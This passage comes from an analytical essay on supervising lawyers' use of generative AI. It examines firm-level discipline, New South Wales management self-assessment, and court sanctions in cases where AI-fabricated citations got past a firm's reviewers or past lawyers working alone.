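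Firms can also comply only on paper. *In re Phillips*, an Arizona case decided in 2010, concerned Phillips, the owner of a consumer law firm that had 38 lawyers and about 33,000 clients between 2004 and 2006. After earlier disciplinary proceedings, the firm adopted a written ban on pressuring clients to stay. Employees still pressured clients, and the firm based part of employees' bonuses on how many clients they retained. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the finding that Phillips had failed in his management duties. A firm could make the same mistake with AI by requiring lawyers to verify every citation while setting targets that leave no time to do it.

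Compliance could also be a burden, especially for small practices. A solo lawyer may need nearly as long to write an AI policy as a firm of fifty does, and has nobody to share the work with. A regulator can reduce the burden by requiring less of small practices, but each exemption removes a check from practices that already have the fewest.

### Forty citations and a second reader

A simple calculation shows what a second reader might add. If a brief has 40 citations and the model fabricates 6.57 percent of them, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the draft will contain 2.6 fabricated citations on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the author finds 70 percent of the fabricated citations before the brief goes out, and that a reviewer finds 70 percent of those the author missed.

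| Who checks the brief | Average number of fakes left | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6 | 93% |
| Author only | 0.79 | 55% |
| Author, then an independent reviewer | 0.24 | 21% |
| Author, then a reviewer who skips half of all briefs | 0.51 | 38% |
| Author, then a reviewer who misses everything the author missed | 0.79 | 55% |

The percentages are based on the assumption that errors occur independently. A court can sanction a lawyer for a single fake, so the percentages may matter more to the lawyer than the averages do.

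The benefit depends on the reviewer's misses being statistically independent of the author's. Two lawyers who both judge a citation by whether it looks plausible will tend to miss the same errors, even if they work in different cities. A reviewer who looks up every case is much more useful. Trust can also reduce the benefit, because a reviewer who trusts the author enough to skip half the briefs provides only half the benefit.

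On the same numbers, diluted responsibility would cancel the benefit of a second reader only if the author became considerably more careless. If the reviewer reliably catches 70 percent, two readers do better than one careful author unless the author stops checking altogether. If the reviewer skips half the briefs, the pair does worse only if the author's own catch rate falls from 70 percent to below about 54 percent, which could happen in a busy office.

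Filing more briefs can also cancel out the benefit. A solo lawyer who files ten such briefs a year would send out about eight fakes. If a reviewed practice used AI to file 40, it would send out more than nine, despite its much better process. The catch rates would probably also fall, since neither reader would have four times as many hours.

The problem of volume arose before generative AI, in *Phillips*. The hearing officer found that the firm's heavy caseloads made lawyers likely to miss client meetings, and criticised its willingness "to tolerate a few errors for the sake of volume and efficiencies". Two members of the commission that reviewed the case objected that fewer than 1 percent of 33,000 cases had shown problems. But even half of 1 percent would be 165 cases.

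Choosing a better model might help more than adding a second reader. At the 1.23 percent fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues found for the best version they tested, an author working alone would leave about 0.15 fake cases per brief, fewer than the reviewed practice leaves with GPT-5.1. This estimate counts only fake cases, but a second reader may also notice a weak argument or a missed deadline, which a lower fabrication rate wouldn't fix.

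### How New York and New Jersey used their powers

New York and New Jersey made law firms subject to professional discipline in the 1990s, and by 2011 no other state had followed. New York's 1996 rules required a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers followed the professional rules, and to supervise their work adequately. According to McShea, only one of the state's four regional appeal courts, the one covering Manhattan and the Bronx, then gave its disciplinary committee the power to investigate firms. By early 2001, the reported results were two private admonitions, both to small firms for minor misconduct.

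Schneyer counted five cases of public discipline against firms from 1997 to 2011, four in New Jersey and one in New York. One New Jersey firm had parked a rented camper van covered in its advertisements at the site of a gas explosion. The New York firm had neglected immigration clients' cases and shouted at clients who couldn't pay extra fees on the spot. Only one of the five decisions punished a firm for breaching the broad management duty in Rule 5.1. That decision was little more than a page long and didn't say what the firm had done, so other firms could learn nothing from it.

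None of these decisions ordered a firm to improve its procedures. In *Phillips*, the Arizona court put a manager on probation with 21 conditions, most of which required better systems at the firm. A state without the power to discipline firms can therefore still change how a firm works, as long as it can identify the manager responsible.

Schneyer concluded that he had been wrong to expect firm discipline to do much to enforce management duties. Disciplinary agencies mostly wait for complaints, and a client whose lawyer missed a hearing complains about the lawyer, not the office calendar. "Reasonable efforts" is also a vague standard that takes time and money to litigate. He still saw no harm in keeping the power to discipline firms, and he credited New York's rules with prompting bar committees to publish useful guidance on matters such as conflict-of-interest checks.

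Five cases in fourteen years are too few to show whether disciplining firms deters bad management, because most firms had little reason to expect it, but they do show that giving a regulator the power to discipline firms is not enough. A state that extended its disciplinary rules to AI platforms could easily bring just as few cases if it relied on complaints from customers who don't know that anything is wrong.

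### What happened in New South Wales

By 2011 Schneyer preferred management-based regulation, which New South Wales, Australia, had tried. In 2001 the state allowed law practices to become companies whose shares anyone could own. In return, each incorporated practice had to appoint at least one lawyer as a director responsible for maintaining "appropriate management systems".

The legislation didn't define those systems. The state's legal services commissioner, Steve Mark, worked with practitioners, educators and an insurer to identify ten areas that often led to complaints, including negligence, delay, poor communication, billing, conflicts of interest and supervision. *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) describes the process. When a practice incorporated, the regulator asked its director to complete a self-assessment form within three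 months. The form gave examples of suitable procedures, and the director rated the practice in each area. The regulator offered advice and followed up if the practice fell short, but required nothing more if the director reported compliance.

Admitting a gap was not itself an offence, which gave directors some reason to be candid. The regulator could also audit a practice, but around 2010 it carried out only seven or eight formal audits a year, so practices did most of the checking themselves.

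Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, tested whether this reduced complaints by comparing each practice's annual complaints per practitioner before and after its self-assessment. Across about 630 practices, the average rate fell by roughly two-thirds. The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2008-09* (2009) reports a sample of 620 forms and a later rate "well under one third" of the earlier one, which implies a slightly larger drop. Complaints against unincorporated firms showed no clear trend over the same period, so a general decline in complaints doesn't explain the result.

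This evidence is encouraging but falls well short of proving that self-assessment caused the drop. Practices chose whether to incorporate, so assignment to the programme wasn't random. Comparing each practice with its own past accounts for fixed differences, such as a practice always having been careful, but not for changes that arrived at the same time as the form. A practice that incorporates might also hire a manager, buy new software or take on different clients. Comparison with unincorporated firms can't rule this out, because they went through neither incorporation nor self-assessment. Sending the form to a randomly chosen half of the new companies first would have separated the effects of the two.

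The sample also included only practices still operating in 2008, so any that had failed after self-assessment were excluded. Complaints could also have fallen without any fall in errors, because a practice that learned to handle unhappy clients better might settle more disputes before they reached the regulator. Two of the three researchers, including Mark himself, worked for that regulator, though the paper discloses this and calls its evaluation preliminary.

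It is harder to explain why practices that rated their systems highly did no better than those that gave themselves low marks. Parker and colleagues had considered that the programme might produce only ineffective "box-ticking", but they concluded that the assessment had prompted practices to learn, whatever their starting point. Schneyer provides some support for this, reporting that 56 percent of the practices had substantial discussions with the regulator and made substantial changes. But the ratings would also have made no difference if incorporation, or something else that came with it, had caused the drop, or if directors were poor judges of their own systems.

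Fortney and Gordon later surveyed directors. Most agreed that self-assessment had taught them something and helped them improve their service, while some saw it as a box-ticking exercise. The survey adds only modest support because it records the directors' own opinions and Gordon worked for the regulator. The idea spread to Canada, where a task force at the Law Society of British Columbia proposed a scheme in which firms would register, name a representative and assess themselves.

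Evidence from the neighbouring state of Victoria gives more reason for caution. In *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings* (2019), Sklar, Taouk and colleagues analysed complaints made there from 2005 to 2015. Lawyers in smaller practices had higher odds of a complaint. So did lawyers in incorporated practices, even though those practices had to maintain management systems and faced closer oversight than traditional firms. The result for incorporated practices doesn't contradict the New South Wales result, because a practice can improve and still attract more complaints than other practices. But it does suggest that lawyers who incorporate differ from those who don't, in their clients or kinds of work if not in their competence.

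The New South Wales programme is especially relevant to solo practitioners. Of the 902 incorporated practices in the state in February 2010, 685 had a single principal. Solo practices therefore probably made up much of the study's sample, and the programme's burden evidently didn't stop hundreds of them from joining. If self-assessment caused the improvement, much of it probably came in practices with no partner to read the work.

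But the form was suited to problems that a better routine can fix. More than half of the complaints to the commissioner were consumer complaints, about matters such as delay, poor communication and unclear fees. A solo lawyer can deal with many of these by setting up a diary system or rewriting a standard letter once. However, a lawyer has to check every document for fabricated citations, and a client who receives advice based on a non-existent case is unlikely to know there is a reason to complain.

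## Court cases in which a firm's review failed

When a judge demands that lawyers explain a fabricated citation, they often have to say under oath who drafted the document, who checked it and what the firm's rules were. The judges' resulting orders give the most detailed public accounts of how errors get past a firm's people.

### Signatures on unread work

Steven Schwartz wrote the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* and did all the research for it, using ChatGPT. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and did not read the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers searched for those cases and could not find them. The judge fined both men and their firm $5,000 jointly.

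Three lawyers signed a motion in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit over a hoverboard that exploded in a Wyoming family's home. Thomson recounts in *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* that eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. The drafter had used the in-house AI tool of his firm, Morgan & Morgan, a very large personal injury practice. T. Michael Morgan, also of that firm, and a local lawyer had signed the motion without reading it. In February 2025 the judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each. A court later refused to admit Morgan to a case in Massachusetts.

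Lawyers from out of state often need a colleague licensed in the local court to join them on a case, and that colleague is supposed to be a check on their work. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), heard in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, the local lawyer was Gary Buckles, who admitted that he had never reviewed the filings and had joined the case "as a favor". Eleven filings contained 14 invented cases and 14 other false or misquoted authorities. Harrison Howie, who signed all eleven, said he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and that it had changed his citations. The judge sanctioned Buckles and two other lawyers who had stayed on the case without questioning the filings.

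A Delaware federal judge was more lenient in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said the brief had reached him at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Rewarding him for owning up makes sense, but sparing him gives other local lawyers less reason to insist on seeing drafts early enough to check them.

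Having more lawyers sign a filing does not seem to help much. In a February ruling in the patent case *Lexos v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had breached Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities. It released one from further sanctions and punished the others according to their roles. That is fair to the individuals, but it also penalizes signing a filing unread less than drafting one carelessly, as the fines in *Wadsworth* did.

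### Work passed between firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) involved two firms with ample resources. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers used it in the filing without knowing that AI had produced it. Nobody at either firm looked up the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

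Michael Wilner, a former judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, spotted two of the bad citations. The firms then sent him a corrected brief that still contained other bad citations. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 but did not punish the individual lawyers, because he saw the failure as collective. The ABA Journal quotes him as saying that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost put the bogus material into a judicial order.

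Hagens Berman, a large firm that represents plaintiffs, also failed to catch errors in several briefs it filed in a lawsuit about the website OnlyFans. An outside lawyer working with the firm had used ChatGPT on the briefs. A federal judge in California imposed sanctions in December 2025.

These cases give some support to the old objection that shared responsibility makes each person less careful. Either firm could have prevented the problem with a one-line email telling the other whether anyone had read the cited cases.

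### Juniors, chambers and a client's own research

*Ayinde* was a joint ruling on two English matters. In one, Sarah Forey, a very junior barrister, had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against Haringey council. When the council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked about them, the law centre instructing her replied as if the problem were cosmetic. In the other, a solicitor had filed material citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. He had relied on his client's AI research without checking it.

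The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but did not start them, partly because she was so junior. It also raised questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work.

The judges addressed heads of chambers as well as managing partners because barristers in chambers are mostly self-employed. A junior barrister can look like a member of an organisation even though nobody reads her drafts. By demanding practical measures, the court tried to make somebody responsible for this lack of supervision, but it let the chambers decide what those measures should be.

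### The owner who did not read the brief

In most of these cases, the punished supervisor had also signed a filing or taken an active part in the case. *Hill v. Workday* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is unusual because the judge punished Lenden Webb, the owner of a small California firm, mainly for failing to supervise. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such sanctions as apparently rare.

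In July 2025, Katherine Cervantes, an associate at the firm, drafted her client's part of a short brief in a discrimination lawsuit. She used CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. According to the court's earlier order, *Hill v. Workday* (2025), the firm had just acquired the tool and was using it for the first time. Cervantes asked a paralegal to check the citations, but the paralegal missed one, and Cervantes did not look at it herself. Judge Peter Kang found that the case in that citation did not exist and that the brief misdescribed another case.

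Cervantes first suggested that the software had copied the wrong reference. Kang found this highly improbable because the party names, docket number, date, court and database number were all mismatched. He called the reference a "Frankensteinian legal citation". At the hearing, Cervantes suggested a copying error instead.

Webb's name was in the signature block, but he had not read or checked the brief or supervised her use of the tool. He told the court that he had trained her and worked with her for seven years. He had also read the publisher's disclaimer about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the product could invent cases. Webb was the person best placed to act on the disclaimer, but he chose to believe the representative.

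He then missed a hearing and did not respond to an order. He explained that he had thought the judge wanted to hear only from those who wrote the brief, and that his firm had stopped monitoring the case after the client replaced it. Kang accepted the explanation.

Kang judged Webb's conduct using a three-part framework from *Mattox*. The first part is whether the lawyers verified every authority in a recognised legal source, since relying on an automated tool is not enough. The second is whether they were candid, disclosing the use of AI and promptly correcting the record. The third is whether senior lawyers carried out their supervisory duties under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, and whether the firm had safeguards to prevent a repetition.

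Under the third part, the court looks beyond the drafter to "the institutional culture that permitted unverified authority to reach the ...". Not having a policy counts against the firm. In *Mattox*, the firm that had referred the case to Howie had no AI policy for work it sent to outside lawyers, and apparently reviewed none of his filings.

Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, read and understand all pleadings and check their citations. This is stricter than Rule 5.1, which requires only reasonable efforts, and the SRA's guidance, which allows sampling for much routine work. Read literally, it would require a department head to repeat the citation check on everything the department files. The standard probably applies best to lawyers who, like Webb, have their names on the document. Other courts are free to disagree, since this is one magistrate judge's order.

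The legal basis Kang used may prove more important than the standard he applied. Rule 11 does not apply to disputes over the exchange of evidence, so he relied on the court's inherent power and its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional rules. He could therefore enforce the supervisory duty himself, whereas disciplinary agencies mostly wait for a complaint.

Webb had to pay $1,001 personally, circulate the orders to his lawyers and paralegals, take four hours of training and share the course materials with his staff. California lawyers generally have to report court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which probably explains the amount.

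By then the firm had introduced weekly training and citation-checking software, and required staff to read every cited case. Kang credited Webb for these measures but noted "with some lingering concern" that none of them described how Webb himself, whose failure the order was about, would check citations in briefs filed under his name.

### When the firm already had a policy

Webb's firm was small and new to its software, but larger firms with written AI policies have made the same errors. Courts have had to decide whether a policy protects the firm, the lawyer or neither.

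*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) involved Butler Snow, a large firm defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. William Cranford drafted two motions. Another lawyer, Matthew Reeves, who reviewed the motions, introduced the errors by adding citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. William Lunsford, a partner who led their practice group, was also on the signature block and did not check the citations. Opposing lawyers reported the problem, and five citations proved false or did not support the argument.

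The judge thought a fine would be too weak, since the errors had appeared despite the firm's training, AI policies and reputation. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. They also had to give copies of the order to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She did not sanction the firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct and had responded thoroughly once it learned of the errors.

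EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions such severe penalties. It argues that fake citations usually do little substantive harm and that judges should distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. The distinction is sound, but the claim about harm is harder to accept after *Lacey*, where the harm was small only because the judge looked up the cited cases.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a failed review in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. Richard Rollo, the lawyer who signed the brief, chaired the AI subcommittee at the prominent firm Richards, Layton & Finger. He was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to draft and condense his arguments. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, but Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.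 He filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking them afterwards.

The defendants in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* found invented quotations in the brief from Rollo's side within five days. According to the judge, Will (2026), Rollo's side filed a corrected brief the following day that removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false accounts of what the cases held. Rollo's side then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately before telling the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

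Delaware's version of Rule 11 holds a firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances, so Will asked the firm to show that there were. In November 2026 she accepted its policy and training as enough, according to Brinsa. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics course before the brief went out. Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself. Will did not order him to take more training because he had already completed several courses and led the firm's own.

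The table compares how courts divided responsibility between the lawyers and their firms.

| Case | Check before filing | Individual lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | A colleague signed without reading the cases | Two fined jointly with the firm | Shared the $5,000 fine |
| *Lacey* | Neither firm looked up the citations | Not punished | Two firms paid $31,100 |
| *Johnson* | Reviewer added unverified citations | Three reprimanded and removed from the case | Spared, partly for its policy and training |
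| *Hill* | Paralegal missed a fake case | Associate sanctioned; owner fined $1,001 | Owner had to circulate orders and training materials |
| *Leiske* | Junior lawyer and paralegal checked citations | Signer ordered to pay $2,500 | Spared for its policy and training |

Sparing a firm that has a policy gives other firms a reason to write one. It is also hard to see what more instruction Richards, Layton & Finger could have given, since the lawyer who broke the rules was helping to run the programme. But policies and courses are now common at large firms. If they count as exceptional circumstances, the exception could cover most of the firms that can afford to prevent these errors, while small firms without compliance staff remain jointly liable. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports a New York decision that imposed $10,500 on a lawyer and his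 firm after he admitted he had not verified an AI-assisted brief.

Staff can ignore written rules, as they did in the Arizona case *Phillips*, so a court might do better to ask whether the firm ever tested its policy. It could ask how often anyone compared filed briefs with their sources, or what happened to the last lawyer who skipped the check.

In *Johnson*, *Mattox* and *Leiske*, lawyers used AI to improve a draft, as well as or instead of using it for the initial research. A citation check covers only the text that existed when the checker read it. If someone then asks a model to tighten the argument, the model may change a quotation or insert a case that the check didn't cover. Firms could easily fix this by making the citation check the last step before filing and repeating it after any AI edit.

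### Sullivan & Cromwell's second review

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent firms in New York, appears to have had more safeguards than any other firm in these cases. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and linked to forced-labour scams in Cambodia. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, raised errors in the citations, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. On 18 April the Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised in a letter to the judge, Martin Glenn.

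Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* reproduces much of his explanation. The firm had two compulsory training modules on AI and tracked who completed them. In its office manual, it told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The people preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm's separate procedure for reviewing citations, which applied whether or not AI had produced them, also missed the errors.

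A policy on AI use works only if the drafter follows it, so one careless person can defeat it. A second review should catch errors even when the drafter has broken every rule, but this firm's review did not. It also missed mistakes that the firm attributed wholly or partly to people, which suggests that the review was weak in general and not just unprepared for AI.

The schedule attached to the letter lists about 40 corrections across the motion and related documents. Many fixed minor errors, such as wrong page or volume numbers and small mistakes in citation style, so the number overstates how much AI invented. Other errors were serious. Some quotations did not appear in the cases cited, and the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. The firm then reviewed all its other filings in the matter and, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, found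 no further errors that it believed were AI-related.

Dietderich's letter does not explain why the second review failed. Time pressure is an obvious possibility, since this was an emergency motion and a reviewer in a hurry may check the form of a citation without opening the case. Above the Law suggests that people unconsciously edit more lightly when software has done more of the early work. That is also plausible, and both factors could have contributed, but one motion is not enough evidence to distinguish between them.

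The case shows that a client or insurer can't learn much about what share of errors a second review catches just by confirming that a firm has one. Sullivan & Cromwell had AI training, a verification rule and a separate citation review, and would have said so if asked. It would have been more useful to ask whether the reviewer opens every cited case and whether anyone can file before the review is complete.

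### Errors that leave no record

Outsiders found the errors in nearly all of these cases. Opposing lawyers found them in *Mata*, *Johnson*, *Leiske* and the Sullivan & Cromwell matter, and the judge or a court-appointed official found them in *Lacey* and *Hill*. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) concludes that lawyers now have to vet their opponents' citations as well as their own.

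Opposing parties can also miss false citations. In a case involving the company IBSpot.com, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted that the other side's brief had flagged one quotation that was not in the cited opinion. The judge eventually dealt with at least eight false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). One of the lawyers responsible dismissed her firm's junior attorney and had to pay $4,000. The other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

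These cases don't show how often firms catch their own errors, because no judge hears about a fake case that a partner deletes from a draft. Suppose a large firm's drafts contain 2,000 fabricated citations in a year and its reviewers remove 99 percent of them, so that 20 reach the courts. A solo practitioner whose drafts contain 20, and who checks none of them, would also file 20. The public record would look the same for both, although the firm's reviewers removed 1,980.

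When a failure does come to light, the court hears about it from people with something to lose. Cervantes changed her explanation. Howie's side first called its invented cases "clerical and formatting errors", and Rollo initially blamed a paralegal's check. Judges can test these accounts by questioning the lawyers and demanding records, as Will did when she asked for a timeline of who had entered the prompts. But they seldom see the work being done, and they may decide who was responsible without establishing why a reviewer missed the error.

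The cases are therefore good evidence about how checks fail. Lawyers trusted an old colleague, delegated the check to someone junior, assumed that another firm had done it, or edited with AI after the check. A firm can use the cases to look for the same weaknesses in its own procedures. We can't tell from them how often a partner's review catches errors, because that requires a count of the errors in drafts before the partner reads them. Firms could keep such a count, though few would want to publish it. A researcher could also plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find.

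## Court cases against lawyers who practise alone

In *Hill v. Workday*, the judge could hold a firm's owner responsible for an associate's brief. When one lawyer drafts, checks and signs a brief, a court can punish only that lawyer and has no manager to order to supervise the next brief.

Court opinions record who signed a document but not who else was in the office, so readers often can't tell whether a lawyer really works alone. A firm named after one lawyer may employ several others. Individual cases also can't show how common solo practice is among the lawyers caught. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses a public database to examine that question. The five lawyers in the table apparently had nobody checking the relevant work, but only the last two records show much more than that.

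| Lawyer | Evidence of working alone | How the errors arose | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir Mostafavi, California | Firm bears his name | ChatGPT rewrote his drafts | The court |
| Kenneth Keefe, Florida | Firm bears his name | AI did most or all of the research | Opponent queried two cases; court listed 46 errors |
| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio | Unclear | AI helped draft a brief | The opponent |
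| Shahryar Mazaheri, Ontario | Represented himself | AI helped write four documents | Apparently the opponent, his own regulator |
| "Mr Dayal", Victoria (a court pseudonym) | Ran his own practice | A research tool in his office software made a list of cases | The judge and her staff |

### How the errors got in

Mostafavi wrote the first drafts of his appeal briefs himself. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal says he then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He did not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fake, although most of the cases existed. The court fined him $10,000. The opposing lawyer missed the fake quotations and said in the Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'* (2025) that he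 had been too busy writing his own briefs to check.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon argues that the tools amplified each other's fabrications. He is the managing attorney at that court, but the court's opinion shows only that the other tools left the fabrications in. A second chatbot adds little unless it looks up the cases, just as a second human reader adds little if both readers judge by plausibility.

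Keefe seems to have relied on AI for the research itself. He represented the losing side in a Florida property dispute, and soon replaced his first brief with an amended one, saying that "critical issues" needed clarification. At least 31 times, the amended brief cited or quoted real cases for things that were not in them. The other side's lawyers pointed out problems with two of the cases. Keefe's next brief added 15 more errors, including an invented case.

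Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) writes in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* that in January 2026 the court listed all 46 errors and gave Keefe four days to file a copy of every case he had cited, marking the passage that supported each point. He did not respond for more than a month. The court then struck out his briefs and had its clerk write to his clients, in case they did not know what was happening. Keefe finally replied that he had missed the order, and mentioned that he had been preparing for a trip to Japan. In a larger office, a colleague might have opened the order or called the clients.

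Wilson had sued the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company, and the city told the federal court that four cases in her brief did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she did not admit until a contempt hearing that she had used AI and could not find the cases.

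Mazaheri represented himself. The Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, had his licence suspended in November 2024, and he used AI to write his challenges to the suspension and the evidence. A tribunal ordered him to pay the Law Society $31,150 in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that the previous Canadian record for AI-related penalties was $17,550.

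AI can also invent facts. Stephen Aarons, who may or may not practise alone, was appealing a client's murder conviction in New Mexico. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that his brief contained false police testimony and nonexistent witnesses. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and criticised his lack of remorse. A citation checker would not have caught these errors, because finding them required comparing the brief with the trial record.

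### Why they did not check

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could make things up. "I looked at the format, not the content," he told the Daily Journal. Keefe said he had not fully appreciated the risk. The Florida court replied that such ignorance "defies belief" three years after *Mata*. Inexperience does not explain Keefe's case, since a post on the legal blog Property Insurance Coverage Law refers to his forty-year career.

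404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, collected explanations from court records. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One in Indiana, who had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to draft it and said he had no time to review the draft carefully. A Florida lawyer was handling an appeal without pay, in an area he did not know well. He hired a freelance paralegal at his own expense and filed the draft without reviewing its authorities. Others mentioned a spouse's death, vertigo, or an internet outage as a midnight deadline approached.

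These lawyers worked in offices of various sizes and were trying to limit their punishment, so their explanations are weak evidence of what caused the errors. The explanations can still be checked against the lawyers' actions, which suggest that lack of access to a legal database explains little. Wilson could find 1,395 pages of real case law. Keefe later filed replacement briefs with verified citations. A Louisiana lawyer in 404 Media's collection had Westlaw, but said she mistakenly verified her citations with its AI research tool instead of its standard database.

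Lack of time is a more plausible explanation, at least for the Indiana lawyer. That explanation doesn't fit Keefe, who chose to rewrite his first brief and could have looked up the cases then. Lack of money may matter too, but some lawyers who could pay for help spent the money on drafting. Ropes & Gray's *New Mexico*, part of the law firm's tracker of court orders on AI, describes *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), in which a lawyer hired a freelancer through an online service and filed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited. Paying the freelancer to check a brief the lawyer had drafted might have prevented the error.

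*Noland* is the strongest evidence for blaming a lack of supervision. Anyone who looked up one of the brief's 23 quotations at random would have had a 91 percent chance of finding a fake, so even the light sampling a busy partner might do would probably have stopped it from being filed.

But many of the lawyers who blamed an assistant were responsible for checking the assistant's work, and they did not open the cases either. As in *Lexos*, having more lawyers did not help in an Australian family case described in Lawyers Weekly's *Solicitor, two counsel referred to regulator for AI use*, where a solicitor and two barristers all conceded that they had not verified the authorities. In most of these cases, it seems the lawyers could have checked but did not think they needed to, or trusted someone else to have done it. A solo lawyer who makes that mistake has no colleague to correct it, so working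 alone probably makes the error more likely to reach a court without being its cause.

### Fines and referrals

Courts most often try to deter carelessness with financial penalties. Ham (2026), in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*, used a public database to count 806 cases worldwide by mid-January 2026, including ones brought by people without lawyers. At least 186 involved monetary sanctions, and judges had referred 70 to a regulator.

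Whether a fine alone is large enough to deter lawyers from skipping checks depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking a brief takes six hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, and that one unchecked brief in five leads to a fine. Skipping the check saves $1,800, so the fine would have to exceed $9,000 for its average cost to outweigh the saving. Mostafavi's $10,000 fine is above that amount. Aarons's $5,000 fine and Keefe's $1,500 fine are below it, and $500 of Keefe's was for answering the court late.

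The consequences can go beyond fines. Keefe also had to pay the other side's legal fees for answering his amended brief, and the court referred him to the Florida Bar. A Hawaii lawyer who had to pay only $100 told 404 Media that the news coverage was bad for business. Ham, who represents lawyers in disciplinary proceedings, warns that a California lawyer could face a suspension of 30 days or more and have to notify every client. That would be especially hard on a solo practitioner, who has no partner to keep the cases moving.

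Courts could also fine lawyers for each error. Rothstein-Youakim cites an Oregon appeal court that charged a lawyer $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or misstated legal point. At those rates, the 21 fake quotations in Mostafavi's opening brief would have cost him $21,000, and Keefe's 46 errors would have cost about $45,000. Fining each error gives lawyers more reason to look for every fake than a flat fine does, because a flat fine is the same whether a brief contains one fake or many.

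Warnings don't always seem to work. Keefe added new errors after his opponent pointed out old ones. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer kept repeating his errors after the other side exposed them. The judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a trial. But lawyers with colleagues also repeat errors. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that an assistant district attorney cited non-existent cases in a trial court, then misused more cases on appeal. Georgia's Supreme Court barred her from appearing before it for six months.

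Keefe repeated his errors before any court had punished him for them, and the other two apparently did as well. These cases are therefore better evidence about warnings than about whether a fine changes what a lawyer does next. To test the effect of fines, a researcher would have to follow lawyers after they were fined and compare them with similar lawyers who received only a warning.

Wilson's case shows another limit, which is that a fine can go unpaid. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500 in October 2025 and later agreed to instalments of $250 a month, but she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. In November, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, which protects future clients in a way that an unpaid fine cannot. The suspension was not only about AI, since the complaint covered five client matters and she had lost a $625,000 malpractice case over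 a roofing dispute.

### Training, certificates and warnings to other judges

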